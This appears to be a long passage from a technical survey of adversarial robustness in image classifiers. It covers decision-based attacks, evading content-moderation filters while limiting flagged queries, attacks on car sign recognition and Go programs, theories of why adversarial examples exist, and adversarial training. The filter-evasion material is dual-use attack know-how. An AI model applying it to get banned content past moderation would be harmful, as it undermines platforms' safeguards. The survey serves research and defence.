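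On a 224×224 photograph, a distance of 0.84 means a typical change of about half a brightness step per colour value. Making the model give a label the attacker has chosen is much harder than causing any wrong label. HopSkipJump's targeted changes were still larger after 20,000 queries than its untargeted ones were after 1,000.

### Counting the queries that matter

Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can upload thousands of holiday photographs without trouble, but a few rejected pictures may cost the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed counting flagged queries, meaning those that the system classifies as bad, separately:

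cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. In tests on ImageNet, the researchers treated the original label as the flagged one. To reach an ℓ2 distance of 10, HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555, of which 3,843 were flagged.

Much of the waste comes from binary search. If the boundary lies at one of 1,000 positions between an accepted image and a banned one, binary search finds it in about ten queries, but about half of them are flagged. An attacker who starts at the accepted end and moves one position at a time may need 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Searching in coarse steps and then fine ones takes about 63 queries at most, two of them flagged.

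The choice of measure can change which attack looks best. OPT, an older attack, needed 9,731 queries in its original form, far more than HopSkipJump. With one-way searches it needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJump, but about 350 times as many unflagged ones as before. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query does an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much harm as an unflagged one. Even at that ratio, they doubted that ℓ2 attacks would be worthwhile against a real filter.

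The results were better for RayS, a decision-based attack for ℓ∞ changes. In a test on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of sexual images, a modified version reached a median change of 32/255 after 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Facebook did, the attack would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes were noticeable, and this detector was much harder to evade than the laboratory models. A likely reason is that it accepted only ordinary 8-bit images, so the attack could not measure improvements smaller than 1/255.

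A defender can also look for suspicious sequences of queries, since decision-based attacks often send up to tens of thousands of very similar inputs (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, 2026). Attacks transferred from a ready-made substitute model avoid both kinds of monitoring, but *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that query attacks generally succeed more often. Some newer attacks combine the two, using substitutes to guide the search and queries to correct it.

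### Road signs and commercial cars

An attacker who alters a road sign can't choose the pixels that reach the car's model. The changes must fit on a printed sticker or poster and keep working as the car approaches. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road.

A broader test gave much weaker results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands, using stickers designed on public substitute models to hide stop signs and speed limits. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks probably do not explain the difference, because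 the copies did about as well as the originals or better in laboratory tests. Still, an attack could be completely reliable against a particular car and sign.

One likely reason for the failures is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments and a sticker works at each with an independent probability of 90%. The sign then has only a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of staying hidden throughout. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it an 88% chance of being detected. Real camera frames are not independent, but the difference between the two goals remains. After accounting for this memory, Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded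 at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

### Speech and malware

In speech recognition, the attacker changes a sound wave by less than a listener would notice. If the sound comes from a loudspeaker, the change also has to work despite the room's echoes and noise. The attack succeeds if it produces a wrong transcript, or one that the attacker chose. Boundary Attack needs only a yes-or-no test of success, so an attacker could base this test on the share of wrongly transcribed words. Brendel and colleagues suggested this but tested only images.

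Changes to malware are more tightly limited because the altered file must still run and do its harm. Changing every byte slightly, as an image attack does with colour values, would usually break the program. The attacker therefore needs edits that don't affect its behaviour, such as adding content that the program never uses. The attacker also has to test that each candidate still works, and query counts leave out this work. A small ℓ∞ distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the program's behaviour, so robust accuracy on images is weak evidence of a malware detector's robustness.

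### Superhuman Go programs

An attacker playing Go can only make legal moves, so it has to steer the game into positions that its opponent misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, at superhuman settings. The adversary did not play Go well in general. Its main method, the cyclic attack, leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and overlook that the ring is about to be captured. Human experts learned to carry out this attack without a computer's help.

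To train an adversary against the Go program KataGo, an attacker doesn't need its weights or gradients, but must be able to run its network on chosen positions. The adversary plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, learns only from its own moves, and queries the network to predict KataGo's replies.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each. The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

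| KataGo's defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known cyclic positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on known cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| More such practice, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, from continuing the same series | 42% | 65,536 |
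| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |

The defences did help against attacks KataGo had been trained against, and after the nine rounds it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to them. But the separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, and its cyclic attack differed from the earlier ones in ways a person would consider minor.

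For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional strength. The new version also lost to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional design is not the cause of the weakness. They now suspect self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself and may rarely reach positions that would expose its mistakes.

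## Why small changes fool models

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The main explanations are networks' near-linearity, the number of input dimensions, too little training data, the patterns in that data, and the way networks store what they learn.

### Local linearity

In the earlier linear example, thousands of tiny changes to an image added up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail in the same way because they are nearly linear around any given image. The fast gradient sign method is evidence for this, since it changes the image along one straight line and often fools the network.

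*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) points out that some adversarial examples violate this local linearity, and that less linear networks have not proved more robust. Linear classifiers can also be robust. In the earlier example, the attack moved the score by 4.8 and changed the label only because the image's score was 2. An image with a score of 10 would have kept its label. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why ordinary images lie so close to the decision boundary.

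### High-dimensional geometry

Theorists have proved that for certain distributions of high-dimensional data, every possible decision boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust on them. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this result can't fully describe photographs, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on them.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, developed a version that depends on the network. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was 90% confident that it saw, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied:

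dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If the images vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, but even the most robust had dimensions of about 250.

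Part of this correlation may come from the method. The starting noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops once the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops early and the images are still mostly noise, so their measured dimension is high. The high dimension may therefore be partly a result of the network's fragility rather than a cause of it.

### Too little data

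In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple problem in which two classes form overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. One labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of √d examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

The reason is similar to the one in the linear example. In the hardest version of the problem, the noise in each coordinate is about d^¼ times as large as the signal. The resulting errors in the classifier's weights mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them all add up. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so it shrinks to the size of the signal when n reaches about √d.

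This account explains why robust training needs more data. Ilyas and colleagues then showed that adversarial changes contain useful information about the class they imitate, which the account does not explain.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label y, written as +1 or −1, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change δ:

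| Useful | Robustly useful |
|---|---|
| E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0 | E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0 |

They proposed that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. To test this, they built a training set in which only such features pointed to the given labels:

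1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each class with the next one in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD towards that label, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The picture still looks the same to a person.
4. Store the altered picture under the target label, so that an obvious dog may now have the label "cat".
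5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
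| Altered images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the changes had exploited only quirks, or "bugs", of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing about real cats from them. The fixed-rule result is more striking, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes would have labelled every dog as the next class and scored close to zero. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

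Hidden features would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. A network given ordinary training on these new images had 85.4% accuracy on normal photographs and 48.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25. One given ordinary training on the original images had only 4.5% accuracy under the same attack.

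### Replies to the features account

Other researchers have confirmed the main result but narrowed the conclusions it supports. Goh found that faint robust cues leak into the randomly relabelled images and account for a small part of the score. This leakage is unlikely to explain the fixed-rule result, where the visible cues mostly point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that seem to be genuine bugs, using an attack that had to fool one network without fooling others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such images, accuracy fell to 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, so the new network learned almost nothing from these changes.

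Crawford and colleagues estimated how common such bugs are in ordinary attacks. They trained four copies of a network from different starting weights and measured how much each successful attack changed the copies' average output. They counted an attack as a bug if this change was small, for instance under a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. By that standard, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Nearly all attacks at the usual budget therefore exploited something the copies shared. The copies could share a mistake, however, so the relabelling experiment is better evidence that attacks exploit real patterns.

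The second experiment has held up less well. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained several models on a version of the filtered images made for ℓ∞ attacks. The models resisted PGD, but all failed against AutoAttack. Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a network trained this way, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found signs that the network trained on filtered images had again learned fragile features from them.

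Researchers also disagree about what the hidden features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that real features should also be useful for other kinds of training, and concludes that the hidden features are not. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers.

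### Accuracy against robustness

If fragile features help a network classify normal images, giving them up should cost accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed how in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), with a model simple enough to work out by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = 3/√d.

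With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03. Each feature is almost useless alone, but their average is centred on 0.03y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −0.06y. The average is then centred on −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.1% of the time. The same budget can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

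No classifier can avoid this trade-off. After the attack, an input usually looks exactly like a normal input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of normal data. A classifier with 99% normal accuracy gets at most a fifth of them wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. In general, a classifier with normal accuracy of 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature.

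The proof assumes that the attack erases every difference between the classes except one unreliable feature, which may not be true of photographs. People still recognise the altered panda, so the photograph must contain enough robust information to identify it. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. Adversarially trained networks do lose accuracy in practice, but some of that loss could come from too little data or imperfect training.

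### Superposition

The features account describes patterns in the data, while superposition concerns how a network stores them. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature inside a network as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works well as long as only a few features are active at a time.

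Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for each of 50 other features. An attacker who raises each of the 50 features by 0.1 raises the layer's value for "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, without adding anything cat-like to the picture. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that superposition, which produces this kind of overlap, is linked to adversarial examples. If they are right, networks with more superposition should be easier to attack, and adversarial training should reduce superposition.

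Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed both predictions in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. They could test only the second in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network. For this test they used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition but does not measure it directly. Images perturbed with PGD also activated about 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for normal images.

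Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features to predict the direction of attacks on toy classifiers. PGD's changes closely matched the predictions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When a layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

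They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. When it had ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, but the attacks on the models with ten dimensions must also have had other causes.

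Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size. This is another difficulty for the superposition explanation, because narrow layers should pack features more tightly and so make a network less robust. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because superposition also depends on how many features a layer represents, and that number may differ between the two kinds of network.

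In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found results that conflict more directly with the second prediction. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features each layer represented. Adversarial training reduced this number by up to 60% in some networks distinguishing ten classes, but increased it by up to a factor of two when there were only two classes. Wider networks also tended to gain features. Gorton and Lewis's result may still fit this pattern, since distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is hard for a small network.

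*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connected superposition with the features account. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and under adversarial training the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The design made this outcome likely, however, because the weak features had a thirtieth of the amplitude of the strong ones.

### Readable gradients

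Adversarial training also makes networks easier for people to read, which is the main result that robustness research shares with interpretability. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value in the input image as a picture. The picture looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it tended to follow edges and other visible parts of the object. Engstrom and colleagues (2019) searched for images that strongly activate a single unit in adversarially trained networks, and found patterns that people could describe much more easily than those from ordinary networks.

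Ilyas and colleagues explain the readable gradients mathematically, using a model with two Gaussian classes. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1, while feature B averages ±0.2 with a variance of 0.01. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so A gets a weight of 1 and B gets 20. The gradient then points almost entirely along B, the feature that a small change can reverse. Robust training acts as if every feature were noisier. If it adds 1 to both variances, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.2, and the gradient points mainly along A, where the classes differ most.

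The effect has limits. In Salvatore and colleagues' experiment, images generated from noise looked like the intended class only for the most robust networks, and only for some classes. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but one with 43% produced nothing recognisable. The images were judged by eye. A readable gradient also shows only which changes to an image would affect the answer, and little about how the network computes it.

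The cause is also uncertain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that with less superposition, single neurons can stand for single concepts. Bereska and colleagues found that robust networks sometimes represent more features, which makes Gorton and Lewis's suggestion doubtful as a general explanation. Ilyas and colleagues warn that if an ordinary network relies on patterns people can't see, an interpretability method that makes its explanations look sensible may hide what the network uses.

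### From explanations to defences

Most of these explanations are compatible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) describes the main ones as "not mutually exclusive", and the experiments support that view. A single network can learn fragile patterns, store them in overlapping directions and respond to them almost linearly. The explanations conflict only when someone presents one as the whole cause.

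These explanations have been less useful for building defences. Adversarial training, the main defence that works, follows from the worst-case loss and would make sense under any of them. The linearity explanation did lead to the fast gradient sign method, which generates attacked images for training with little computation. The data-shortage explanation has been the most useful in practice, and Carmon and colleagues improved robustness by adding unlabelled images to the training data.

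The features account led to the filtered training sets that failed against AutoAttack. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, protects against bugs in particular. It raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at a budget of 1/255, but left it below 1% at 8/255. The superposition and high-dimensional geometry accounts have not yet led to a working defence for real networks. It is still unknown whether training a network to lower the dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured would make it more robust, because none of the 18 networks they compared had been trained that way.

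## Training a model to resist attack

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked inputs that the program generates as it runs. The method aims to solve the worst-case problem described earlier, a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the permitted changes. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. Adversarial training is still the standard defence. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it the most reliable and widely used defence.

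### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. With brightness on the 0–255 scale, each training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8.
3. Run seven PGD steps of size 2 against the current network.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and the original labels.
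5. Update the weights and take the next batch.

The program has to make new attacked images every time, because each update changes the network and so changes which images fool it.

Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although a different change may raise the loss most once the weights are updated. A small update can still lower the maximum loss. If the loss is 2.0 under change A and 1.5 under change B, an update that lowers the loss under A to 1.9 also lowers the maximum to 1.9, as long as the loss under B stays below that. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, makes this argument precise for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks are not quite smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in the experiments the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

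### Attack strength and network size

Most of the computation goes into the attack, so an attack with one step would take much less computation than one with seven. Mądry and colleagues found that training with the single-step fast gradient sign method failed at large budgets. The networks learned to recognise the narrow range of images that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear, so one step finds nearly the same images as PGD and the training works.

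Wong and colleagues later made single-step training work at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but accuracy against PGD can suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high, a failure they called "catastrophic overfitting". Anyone who trains this way therefore has to keep testing the network with a multi-step attack. When the training succeeds, the results are respectable. Their model has 43.21% robust accuracy on the public leaderboard RobustBench, compared with 44.04% for the larger network of Mądry and colleagues.

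Robust training also needs a larger network than ordinary training. A robust classifier's decision boundary has to separate the training images and every permitted change to them, so its shape is more complicated than an ordinary classifier's. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD on handwritten digits, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

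### The TRADES loss

The worst-case loss gives a designer no direct way to choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but would mislabel after a permitted change. In the earlier example of 100 test images, the model mislabelled 5, and an attacker could change its answer on another 60. The ordinary error was 5%, the boundary error 60% and the robust error 65%.

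Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the network's output before and after the attack, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The second term does not use the correct label, so researchers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image because, on the image itself, the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

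The extra term lets the designer choose a balance by setting β. The table shows how a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, did on CIFAR-10 with different values of β.

| β | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by another 5.

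With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, lowered TRADES's accuracy to 53.08%, so most of the improvement was real. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of β, batch size and learning rate, so it still needs careful testing.

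### Robust overfitting

Some of TRADES's lead over the older method came from when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer adversarial training harms robust accuracy on new images, although longer training rarely harms accuracy in ordinary deep learning. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. With further training, its loss on attacked training images kept falling, but its robust accuracy on test images dropped to 48.6%. They called this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%.

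The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training where it did best. With early stopping, the original method had a robust error of 43.2% under PGD, about the same as the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. A separate validation set would avoid this.

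They also tried penalising large weights, cutting patches out of the training images, and blending pairs of images. None of these did better than early stopping. The only method that sometimes did was training with additional unlabelled images, although its results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. This fits the theory that robust classifiers need more data, and most later progress came from more or better training images.

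### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced, even if AutoAttack gave a higher figure. The table follows its record for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic version.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 |
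|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra images from outside the dataset |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The 2018 model is by Mądry and colleagues. Other entries help to explain the rise of almost 22 points by 2020. In 2019, TRADES reached 53.08% with a network of the same size, so about 9 points came from better training. The 2020 paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, also has an entry for the larger network without extra images, at 57.14%. The larger network and further improvements in training therefore added about 4 points, and the extra images added almost 9.

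The 2023 model had the same architecture as the 2020 one but trained on images made by a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into pictures. The quality of these images seems to have mattered more than their number. A 2021 model with the same architecture trained on 100 million images from older generators and reached only 66.10%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They showed that the 2023 network was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. With the same computing, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. Using more computing to train a larger network on more images added another 2 points.

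The 2024 model still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) found no models there from after 2024. *VanillaBench* lists a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the 2024 network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the filter lowered its score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

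### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also used 238 training runs to estimate how much further the same approach could go. They varied the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the quality of the synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. The last term stays the same regardless of either. The researchers converted loss into accuracy using a straight line fitted to their results, which puts a loss of 0.48 at about 90% accuracy. With images from their best generators, the same formula gives a maximum accuracy of only about 84%.

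The computing needed, in arithmetic operations, is about

7,822 × N × D

The figure for language models is about 6 × N × D, where D is the number of words or parts of words. The multiplier is much larger for these image models because a convolutional network uses each weight at many places in an image, and because every training step includes an attack. The image-model formula gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for the record model, which has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images (some of them repeats).

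For a fixed amount of computing, the lowest loss comes from increasing N and D at about the same rate. A hundred times as much computing would allow a network ten times as large to train on ten times as many images, but this would remove only about 42% of the loss above 0.48. The researchers estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

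The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data, since no model in the study had a robust accuracy above 74%. It also applies only to WideResNets trained this way. A better architecture or training method could have a different ceiling, so the estimate is better evidence against scaling up the current method than against robustness in general.

To estimate human accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. Assuming people would also correctly label every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

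The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding these images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. An attack on a robust network often has to add visible parts of another object, which fits the finding that such networks have readable gradients.

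Three labellers from the research team are too few for a precise human score. The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes 90.46% an upper estimate, and its close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. But the examples show that the usual budget sometimes lets an attacker change what a picture shows, so 100% is not a sensible target for this test.

### What robustness costs

A step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation for TRADES with a ten-step attack, measuring it in forward passes through the network.

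| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the image | 20 |
| The network's output on the unaltered image, for the attack | 1 |
| Outputs on both versions of the image, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights, for both versions | 4 |
| Total | 27 |
| Ordinary training step | 3 |

Larger networks and more images multiply the computing this training requires. By the researchers' estimates, the record model took about a thirtieth of the computing used to train Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, although it only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. Once trained, a robust network takes no more computing to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

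Training a model to resist attack also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with two kinds of ordinary model, the best one published for each dataset and one with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Test | Robust models | Their accuracy on unaltered images | Against the best ordinary model | Against a similar architecture |
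|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes.

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model often has a newer architecture. The last column is fairer, but about half of its matches are approximate, since nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact network. On CIFAR-100, where this matters most, using exact matches reduces the average loss from 17.5 points to 14.0. The last column can also understate the loss, because some robust models learned from millions of images that the ordinary ones did not have.

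Robust training on CIFAR-10 now reduces accuracy on unaltered images by less than it used to. The record model has 93.68% accuracy on these images, 5.8 points below the best ordinary model, while the 2018 model is 12.4 points below it. Mixing the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network can narrow the gap further. MixedNUTS, one such combination on RobustBench, has 95.19% accuracy on unaltered images and 69.71% robust accuracy.

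Some of the remaining loss may be avoidable, because ordinary adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy in part without improving robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget was enough to change the network's prediction. Using weaker attacks on these images during training improved ordinary accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy. Using weaker attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

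### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' networks did as well or better when the ℓ∞ budget was smaller than in training, but the digit network's accuracy fell sharply when the budget was just above the 0.3 used in training.

Training a model against attacks under one distance measure partly protects it against attacks under another. On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 also covers an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image, because each colour value then moves by only about 2.3/255. If the same ℓ2 change is concentrated in a few values, those values can move by far more than 8/255, so the training does not cover it.

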